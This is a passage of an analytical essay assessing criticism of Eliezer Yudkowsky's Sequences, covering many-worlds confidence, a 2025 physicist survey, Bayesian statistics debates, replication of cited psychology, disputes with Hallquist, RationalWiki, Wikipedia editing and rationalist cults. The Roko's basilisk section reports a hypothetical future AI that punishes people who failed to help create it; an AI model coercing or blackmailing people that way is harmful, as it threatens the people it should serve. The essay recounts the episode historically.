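One reader defended the posts by quoting Yudkowsky's 2008 statement that he was not writing a textbook, and noted that some early readers had spotted the missing factor. The physicist replied that commenters had pointed out the mistake ten years earlier and the text still contained it. The physicist is right that the posts' rules are wrong, and a reader who relies on them will get wrong answers. But the argument for many-worlds does not use them, and physicists who share Yudkowsky's conclusion reached it from the correct rules.

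### How much confidence the evidence supports

Yudkowsky compared people who ask whether there might be only one world to people who still hope to find the Earth at the centre of the universe. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, agreed that collapse is unlikely and that the rest of the wave function is probably as real as we are, but he objected to the comparison. He argued that astronomers can observe the solar system directly, so the conclusion that the Earth goes round the Sun would hold even if physicists were deeply wrong about fundamental laws, while such a mistake might overturn the conclusion that other worlds exist.

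Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, had made a similar point against Deutsch and other supporters of many-worlds. He accepted that many-worlds is the "obvious, straightforward" reading of quantum mechanics if the theory describes the whole universe and nobody discovers anything that changes it. But he called the inference "brittle". Physicists had proposed an experiment to put a small mirror into a superposition of two slightly different gravitational fields. Aaronson expected it to confirm quantum mechanics, but if it did not, physics would immediately lose the parallel worlds. He would not give odds much different from 50/50 that quantum mechanics holds unchanged up to the scale of everyday life.

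Yudkowsky wrote that other Earths were about as likely to exist as spinning black holes were to conserve angular momentum, a law well tested elsewhere but not, so far as he knew, in black holes. Christiano found this comparison reasonable. But Yudkowsky also called many-worlds "considerably more obvious" than the claim about black holes, and gave no new evidence for this stronger statement.

A physicist on the Effective Altruism Forum defended Yudkowsky's certainty about many-worlds. He had designed atomic interferometers, instruments that split and recombine the quantum waves of atoms, and he found that Yudkowsky kept reaching the same conclusions he had, even where the professional literature was confused. He thought careful reasoning showed many-worlds to be clearly correct, in which case someone who says so firmly deserves more credit than someone who hedges, as with a sum in arithmetic.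 An opponent replied that a person can be right and still overconfident. If the chance that quantum mechanics will be overturned limits a reasonable person to 99.9% confidence, then 99.99999% is a mistake even if many-worlds turns out to be true. The reply is sound because, unlike arithmetic, the extension of quantum mechanics to people and planets depends on future experiments.

### What physicists believe

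Yudkowsky also denied that many-worlds was a personal eccentricity, writing that "a plurality and possibly a majority of theoretical physicists" believed it. Nature ran the largest survey on the subject in 2025, and Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reproduces the results. Nature sent the questions by email to over 15,000 authors of recent papers on quantum topics, and people at a centenary meeting on Heligoland could also take part. More than 1,100 replied, roughly 7%.

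| Preferred interpretation | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Knowledge-based (epistemic) | 17% |
| Many-worlds | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |

Among theorists, 33% chose Copenhagen. Only 15% of all respondents chose many-worlds, which is hard to reconcile with a majority of theorists choosing it, unless theorists were a small part of the sample. The survey is a rough guide to the profession because it had so few replies, and people with strong opinions may have answered more often. Still, it counts against Yudkowsky's claim and shows that many-worlds is a respectable minority view. He expected the next generation to wonder why anyone had still been arguing, but CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found varied opinions at every career stage.

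The same survey suggests that Yudkowsky misjudged his opponents. His complaint about an added law applies to people who think a real wave function physically collapses. Only 29% of Copenhagen supporters said the wave function was real, while 63% said it was only information about probabilities. On the second view, collapse is a change in what the physicist knows and needs no physical law. Aaronson had raised this in 2008, after reading that Niels Bohr, the founder of the Copenhagen school, apparently never wrote of collapse. Yudkowsky answered such views by arguing that equations could hardly predict so well without describing something real. That is a serious philosophical argument, but counting the laws in each theory does not settle it.

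Only 24% of respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct. The rest considered it adequate or useful in some circumstances. Yudkowsky thought physicists who decline to commit themselves in this way should be corrected using probability theory.

### Statisticians on Bayesianism

In *The Dilemma*, Yudkowsky chose many-worlds to show that Bayesian reasoning can settle a question that scientific method leaves open. It is a poor demonstration because specialists dispute whether many-worlds is the simplest theory. Readers suggested a historical case instead, such as general relativity before astronomers confirmed it. But a better example would not answer an objection from Bayesian statisticians themselves.

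In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued that Bayes' theorem only redistributes belief among the hypotheses a person has already listed. They added that in practice every hypothesis on the list is usually false in some respect, and applying the theorem doesn't reveal this. They were writing about a general philosophy that equates Bayesian inference with rationality, not about Yudkowsky. Gelman is one of the best-known Bayesian statisticians, and neither man doubted that Bayesian methods work.

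Suppose a statistician considers two hypotheses about a coin, one that its chance of heads is 50% and the other that it is 70%. Both assume that the tosses are independent. The coin then alternates between heads and tails for 100 tosses. With even prior odds, Bayes' theorem favours the fair coin by about 6,000 to 1. Yet anyone looking at the results can see that the tosses are not independent and can predict the next one.

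Gelman and Shalizi recommended a second step, in which the statistician uses the favoured model to simulate new data, compares them with the real data, and looks for a better model if the two differ. They thought this was closer to Popper's method of trying to refute theories than to Bayesian updating.

A Bayesian can reply that the statistician left out a hypothesis. If "the coin alternates" had been on the list with even a tiny prior, it would easily have become the most probable. An ideal reasoner would begin with every hypothesis a computer program can express, and one LessWrong reader compared this ideal to thermodynamics, which sets limits on every engine but is not a method for building one. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, and a person has to think of the missing hypothesis first. The reply therefore succeeds in defending Bayesianism as a standard for judging reasoning,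 but it gives much less support to Yudkowsky's claim that the standard gives a working scientist stricter guidance than scientific method does.

David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, also attacked the ideal. In *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic*, he argued that probability theory handles "and", "or" and "not", but not the general statements with "all" and "some" that science relies on. His objection is weaker in principle than Gelman and Shalizi's, because the logician Haim Gaifman had shown in 1964 how to assign probabilities to such statements, though not what those probabilities should be.

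### The reported psychology

Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts before psychologists began repeating well-known experiments on a large scale in the 2010s. Many of the original results failed to replicate, so his summaries of the research needed checking.

Anchoring has replicated very well. In the experiment Yudkowsky described, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 typically estimated that 25% of United Nations members were African countries, while people who saw it stop at 65 typically estimated 45%. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested anchoring with other questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, on 6,344 people in 36 groups. They found large effects, larger than those in the study they were repeating.

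Yudkowsky also reported that people consider a $45 scarf a more generous gift than a $55 coat, because the scarf is expensive for a scarf and the coat is cheap for a coat. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 2* (2018) with about 7,600 people and found a slightly stronger effect than the original.

The evidence on priming is mixed. Yudkowsky's essay on the subject opens with the finding that people who have just seen "water" are quicker to identify "drink" as a word. Keith Hutchison and colleagues (2013) found the same kind of effect in 768 people in *The Semantic Priming Project*. The 2014 replications found no effect of pictures of flags or money on political attitudes, but they appeared after the posts, so Yudkowsky could not have relied on them.

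But Yudkowsky also wrote that completely irrelevant information can influence people's estimates. *Many Labs 2* tested a version of this claim and found that people predicted practically the same sales for a smartphone called the P97 as for one called the P17. Anchoring seems to occur only when people consider the number as a possible answer, or at least pay attention to it, so Yudkowsky's general warning was too broad.

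People do commit the conjunction fallacy, but how often depends on the conditions. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and 85% of students judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some critics thought the students had misunderstood the question. Yudkowsky answered with another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which 125 students could win money by betting on a sequence of die rolls. About 65% chose a longer sequence over a shorter one contained within it. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) later found that people made the error with Linda less often when a correct answer earned a small payment, and much less often when they could discuss it in groups of three.

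In his essay on Bayes' theorem, Yudkowsky reported that 15% of doctors solved a screening problem when the figures were probabilities and 46% when they were counts. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) combined 35 papers on such problems and found that about 4% of people solved them with probabilities and 24% with counts. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that counts help, but both rates are far below the ones he reported.

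## Sceptics and cultural critics on academia and cultishness

### Hallquist's defence of scientific institutions

In 2015 Topher Hallquist, a blogger who had written a book against Christian apologists, argued that Yudkowsky taught his readers not to check him against specialists. If so, Yudkowsky's mistakes about physics and psychology matter more. Hallquist called the LessWrong community "against scientific rationality" and accused it of "crackpot tendencies". These quotations come from Scott Alexander's reply on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, which quotes long passages of Hallquist's essay, some of them shortened.

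Hallquist mainly criticised the claim that Bayesian reasoning is stricter than science. Even if an ideal reasoner could do without the rules of science, he wrote, people are plainly not ideal, and dropping the rules would be like abolishing the police because Superman would not need them. Most people are safe because they live in a peaceful society, and few could defend themselves alone. Similarly, Hallquist thought, the social rules and institutions of science may be the only way fallible people can make progress on very hard questions.

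Hallquist also objected to Yudkowsky's impatience. Yudkowsky had imagined a future teacher who scorns past scientists for taking thirty years to solve a problem. Hallquist replied that nobody can make progress faster merely by deciding to. He argued that anyone who hopes to improve on the experts usually has to become one first and learn which mistakes others have already made.

A critic whom Alexander quoted in *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes* (2014) had made a related complaint a year earlier. The critic taught people to evaluate scientific results and valued the skill, but called rationalism "an individualist endeavor" because its followers try to get things right by improving themselves.

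The Superman comparison exaggerates what Yudkowsky proposed, since he wanted scientists to keep insisting on experiments. But he also thought that a careful individual could reach the right answer before the scientific community does. Given Hallquist's argument, Yudkowsky still has to explain how such people would know they had been careful enough.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander agreed that Yudkowsky is often overconfident and said he had told him so. Yudkowsky had referred him to an essay arguing that people who keep track of their uncertainty privately need not keep announcing it, but the essay did not persuade Alexander.

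Alexander rejected the charge of hostility to science and called the Sequences "a cry for textbooks". He argued that nobody would trust a rocket scientist who had never read a book on rockets, yet people who have to weigh difficult evidence have rarely studied how to do it. As a young psychiatrist, he would ask two leading colleagues a patient's question and get opposite answers, with each colleague sure that the research obviously supported him. Advice to trust the experts did not help, because Alexander was now supposed to be one. He also thought specialist knowledge was not enough, and cited a group with doctorates and medical degrees who explained one part of human biochemistry beautifully and then used it to argue that vaccines cause autism.

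Alexander's more precise example comes from parapsychology. A well-conducted meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, had found evidence of psychic powers with p < 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If psychic powers did not exist and the experiments were sound, results this strong would occur less than once in eight billion attempts. Alexander still did not believe in psychic powers, because they would make the laws of nature far more complicated, which gives them a very low prior probability.

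Bayes' theorem shows why the tiny p-value need not change his mind. Suppose someone gives psychic powers a prior of one in a million and a hidden flaw running through the experiments a prior of one in ten. Either would produce strong positive results, so the results rule out chance but barely change the odds between the two. A flaw remains about 100,000 times as probable as psychic powers.

Alexander's argument answers the accusation that the Sequences are anti-scientific. He wanted another tool alongside significance testing, and he pointed out that everyone already reasons this way in some cases. His argument does not answer Hallquist's point about institutions. Psychic powers are an easy case because most scientists agree that the prior is low. Specialists disagree about how simple many-worlds is, and someone working alone has nobody to tell him that he has chosen his prior badly.

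Alexander showed that Yudkowsky invited criticism. Yudkowsky had debated Chalmers in public and told readers of the quantum posts to compare them with a textbook or ask a physicist they trusted. He also said he was relying on the fact that neither Aaronson nor thousands of other readers had reported errors in the physics. But when readers pointed out the mistake in his rules for half-silvered mirrors, they could not insist on a correction as a journal's referee can, and the mistake was still in the text ten years later.

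Hallquist argued that philosophy progresses slowly because its questions are hard. Alexander mostly replied by making the same accusation against Hallquist, who had claimed to have seen through a famous argument for God's existence at about the age of twelve and had given up on a philosopher's defence of Thomas Aquinas after twenty pages. Hallquist's inconsistency does not make Yudkowsky right. One reader asked what philosophy was supposed to be slow compared with, since LessWrong claimed to have solved only two or three of perhaps 200 open problems.

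Hallquist wrongly claimed that Yudkowsky was sure cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky had given odds of 80% to 90% only for the core technology, and had refused to estimate the odds that humanity would last long enough to use it.

Yudkowsky and Hallquist both argued poorly about diet. Yudkowsky had written that nutrition scientists killed millions by ignoring their own evidence, and cited the writer Gary Taubes. Alexander judged about half of Taubes's claims to be wrong, but showed that Hallquist had misunderstood the theory and mocked some statements that leading researchers accept. He also defended the death toll, writing that if obesity kills 370,000 people a year and thirty years of bad official advice made the problem even 10% worse, "millions" is no exaggeration. That comes to about 1.1 million, and the 10% is a guess. Yudkowsky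 chose a weak example to use against a whole field.

In *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), Alexander said he could offer rules for deciding when to trust science, but that they would be "much worse than the intuitions that generated them".

### RationalWiki on the Sequences

Other sceptics criticised LessWrong on RationalWiki, a wiki whose editors attack pseudoscience from an openly stated point of view. The 2021 version of their article *LessWrong* also contains a good deal of praise. The editors recommend Yudkowsky's explanations of ideas from psychology and philosophy, and call his essay on Bayes' theorem interesting and well written. They like his account of "arguments as soldiers", the instinct to defend any argument one has made, however stupid. They also credit the site's members with giving unusually generously to charity and sometimes changing their minds when given a good argument.

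Their overall verdict is harsher: "The good bits are not original and the original bits are not good." The first half puts Muehlhauser's complaint more bluntly. The editors think the posts on bias take their ideas from Kahneman, and they advise people to read him instead. The second half is aimed mainly at the quantum posts, which they say enrage physicists and build up to arguing for Bayesianism "rather than empirical science". Neither claim about the quantum posts is accurate as stated. Aaronson, for one, enjoyed the posts, and Yudkowsky never proposed giving up experiments.

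The editors make a better point when they say that the quantum posts mix a valuable introduction to quantum physics, a defence of many-worlds as if it were proven, and some wild speculation. An uncritical reader may absorb all three and be unable to separate them afterwards. Yudkowsky did warn at the start of the series that many scientists disagreed with him and that he would leave their views until later, but a reader who starts in the middle will miss the warning.

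The editors also criticise LessWrong's avoidance of politics, which goes back to an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that people in political disputes care more about winning than about being right. They largely accept that description, but object that rational people who withdraw leave politics to everyone else, and that libertarian views then passed for neutral ones on the forum.

### Roko's basilisk

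RationalWiki's editors consider Roko's basilisk the most prominent criticism of LessWrong. In July 2010 a member called Roko used Yudkowsky's ideas about decision theory to suggest that a future benevolent AI might punish people who knew they could help create it but did not do all they could. Some readers had nightmares about it. Yudkowsky insulted Roko, warned that discussing such things might give a superintelligence a motive for blackmail, and deleted the post, then banned the subject for several years.

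According to RationalWiki's page *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake" and denied ever having expected a friendly AI to behave in this way. LessWrong's page of the same name says that the ban drew attention to the idea, and that sites such as RationalWiki spread the assumption that LessWrong's members had accepted it.

Yudkowsky's warning shows that he took some danger of this kind seriously at the time, so the episode is fair evidence of his poor judgment as a moderator. It has little bearing on the Sequences, because someone else wrote the post after Yudkowsky had finished most of them.

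### David Gerard and Wikipedia

David Gerard, RationalWiki's system administrator, did much to make the basilisk famous. He became a Wikipedia administrator in 2004 and in 2010 joined LessWrong, where he wrote more than 3,000 comments. At first he found most of the articles very interesting, though he already complained of a personality cult around Yudkowsky. By 2014 much of the site repelled him, particularly the discussions of race and IQ and some members' willingness to listen to neoreactionaries, members of a far-right movement whose leading writer wants to replace democracy with an all-powerful chief executive.

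This history comes from *Reliable Sources* (2024), an investigation Jack Despain Zhou wrote under the pen name TracingWoodgrains. He discussed it in Quillette's *Unreliable Sources* (2024). Zhou warned readers that he was not a disinterested observer and had strong opinions on the matter. Quillette also had an interest, because Gerard wanted Wikipedia to stop using the magazine as a source.

Zhou reviewed years of edits and found that Gerard had become the most frequent editor of Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. By Zhou's account, Gerard expanded the coverage of the basilisk and neoreaction and removed favourable material. Gerard added a survey in which fewer than 2% of members called themselves neoreactionaries, but later deleted it. He also helped research and edit a book on neoreaction by his friend Elizabeth Sandifer, then used the Wikipedia article to cite an essay about the book. Wikipedia's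 editors eventually barred him from editing articles about Alexander, after he supplied a New York Times reporter with material for a critical article.

Gerard declined to comment, telling Zhou it would not be a productive use of his time. In the disputes, he argued that he was following Wikipedia's policy on reliable sources and challenged his accusers to find a conflict of interest in his edits. He also denied that a critic of a fringe movement is in the same position as its advocates. Some LessWrong readers criticised Zhou for explaining the edits through Gerard's disappointments, since events in Gerard's life unknown to Zhou might have mattered more.

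The investigation does not refute RationalWiki's remarks on the Sequences, and an editor's hostility does not make them wrong. But Gerard was involved in the accounts of LessWrong in RationalWiki, Wikipedia and Sandifer's book, so they are not independent of one another.

### *Neoreaction a Basilisk*

Sandifer's book takes the second half of its title from Roko's post. In the main essay she discusses Yudkowsky alongside Curtis Yarvin, the programmer who founded neoreaction under the name Mencius Moldbug, and Nick Land, a former academic who became one of the movement's best-known writers. While she was raising money for the book in 2016, some people accused her of smearing Yudkowsky by association.

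She replied in *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, on her website Eruditorum Press, that Yudkowsky "is not a neoreactionary" and explicitly rejects the movement. She pointed out that the book also discusses the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon, and that nobody would conclude from this that Yarvin was a socialist. She considered Yudkowsky an entertaining crackpot and had included him because she needed someone who "wasn't evil".

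Sandifer treats the three men together mostly because of personal connections. Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky first published the Sequences. The investor Peter Thiel funded projects by both Yarvin and Yudkowsky. Michael Anissimov, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, became a neoreactionary. Former members also told Sandifer that a significant part of LessWrong had once been openly neoreactionary.

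Anissimov, however, told TracingWoodgrains that he had hidden his politics from his colleagues, spoken openly only after losing his job in 2012, and found other rationalists uninterested. Yudkowsky denounced the movement, and Alexander wrote a long rebuttal of it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Reliable Sources* thought the two groups had since grown closer, and mentioned a party that Yarvin gave around a recent conference. All this evidence concerns Yudkowsky's readers and donors, and does not show that anything in the Sequences supports monarchy.

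Sandifer was less careful in a 2022 interview, Current Affairs' *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*. She called Yudkowsky "a kind of weirdo cult leader" who tells people they can learn to make no mistakes by using one trick. But he had warned that Bayesian reasoning can easily go wrong. She also described a general panic over the basilisk, although in 2016 she had written that it did not frighten many people.

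Zhou dismissed the main essay as "leftist free association" and the other five as forgettable. But he did not argue against her reading of the three writers, and she had never presented the book as mainly a refutation of them.

### The cult charge

People who call LessWrong a cult may mean that its members revere a text, follow a leader, expect to be transformed, await a catastrophe or live under someone's control. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. Much of it comes from *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan's August 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with small groups in or near the community, some of them close acquaintances. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, but called the community as a whole "remarkably functional".

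LessWrong's members treat the Sequences as essential reading. RationalWiki's editors suspect that their length encourages reverence, because people who have struggled through so much text want to believe it was worth the effort. Yet readers have disputed the posts in the comments from the beginning, though the editors say other members often voted the refutations down. Alexander complained that Hallquist treated the movement like a religion that would collapse once someone proved its prophet fallible.

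Yudkowsky makes an unlikely cult leader. According to Brennan, he has kept his distance from efforts to organise the community, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and discourages social isolation. RationalWiki's editors acknowledge that he largely left the forum after 2013. They also quote his reply to a critic who had complained of harassment by LessWrong members. Yudkowsky offered the critic a fresh start if he sincerely regretted his posts and added a notice to each one calling Yudkowsky decent and honest. The reply was self-regarding, but it gave Yudkowsky no power over the critic or anyone else.

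Brennan argues that the Sequences themselves imply a promise of transformation, that people who learn to think better can solve all their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. Brennan calls this untrue, and says the community has no mental techniques beyond those in an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Yudkowsky conceded part of this in his 2015 preface, admitting that he had neglected practice. The promise appealed most to people in serious trouble. Most members of the harmful groups were in precarious positions, such as mental illness, unemployment or barely being able to pay for somewhere to sleep.

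Many rationalists also expect AI to cause human extinction unless people make a heroic effort to prevent it. Brennan found that this belief could make ordinary work seem pointless, and that people without the skills for AI research attached themselves to any project that might help. Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right, because a large enough benefit seems to excuse any harm. Yudkowsky had argued, for example, that torturing one person for fifty years would be justified if it spared a vast enough number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan suggests that rationalists should talk more about acts, such as murder, that people should refuse to commit even when they have a good argument for them.

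The small groups exerted control over their members. Researchers at Leverage Research, an independent organisation, lived together and often relied on the organisation for meals, transport and therapy. Its teams kept their work secret from one another. Some held hours-long psychological sessions and came to believe in demons they had first mentioned as a metaphor. At Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, the leader would ask several followers to speak to anyone who objected to his behaviour, then send only the one who agreed with him.

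Brennan does not trace these arrangements to the Sequences, and other groups with the same beliefs did well. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined the community and moved into Benton House, its first shared house. He learned useful skills there and now works as a programmer. Brennan found that groups tended to stay healthy when they had practical goals in the outside world, and went wrong when their members spent long hours analysing one another.

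Most interviewees nevertheless thought beliefs had done more harm than isolation. The Zizians, a loose group that Brennan links to six violent deaths, held a version of decision theory in which people should always escalate when threatened. Brennan is sure this explains the violence, but admits that any account of its inner workings is speculative because the group has no former members. As Yudkowsky describes his own decision theory, rational agents should ignore blackmail, which is very different from attacking whoever makes the threat.

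Rationalists admire people who follow an idea to its consequences and act on it even when others disapprove. Brennan partly credits this habit for their sound early views on COVID-19, but thinks it is dangerous when the idea is wrong. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, told Brennan that rationalists do let others think for them, "but not to the typical authorities". This supports Hallquist's case for institutions, because some people who stopped trusting ordinary science came to rely on an unchecked charismatic leader instead of reasoning better on their own.

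Alexander had answered this kind of criticism in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*. He argued that critics accuse rationalists of never considering the very faults they worry about most, though he allowed that some of the criticism was fair about the movement's early days. He was right that rationalists worried about cults. LessWrong's members discussed the subject so much that search engines began to suggest "cult" beside the site's name, and some members adopted a code word for it. But the worry did not stop the groups that Brennan describes from forming.

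One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, and that their failures merely make better stories. Brennan took this possibility seriously but had no comparison group, so the interviews can show how some rationalist groups went wrong but not whether rationalists form dysfunctional groups unusually often.
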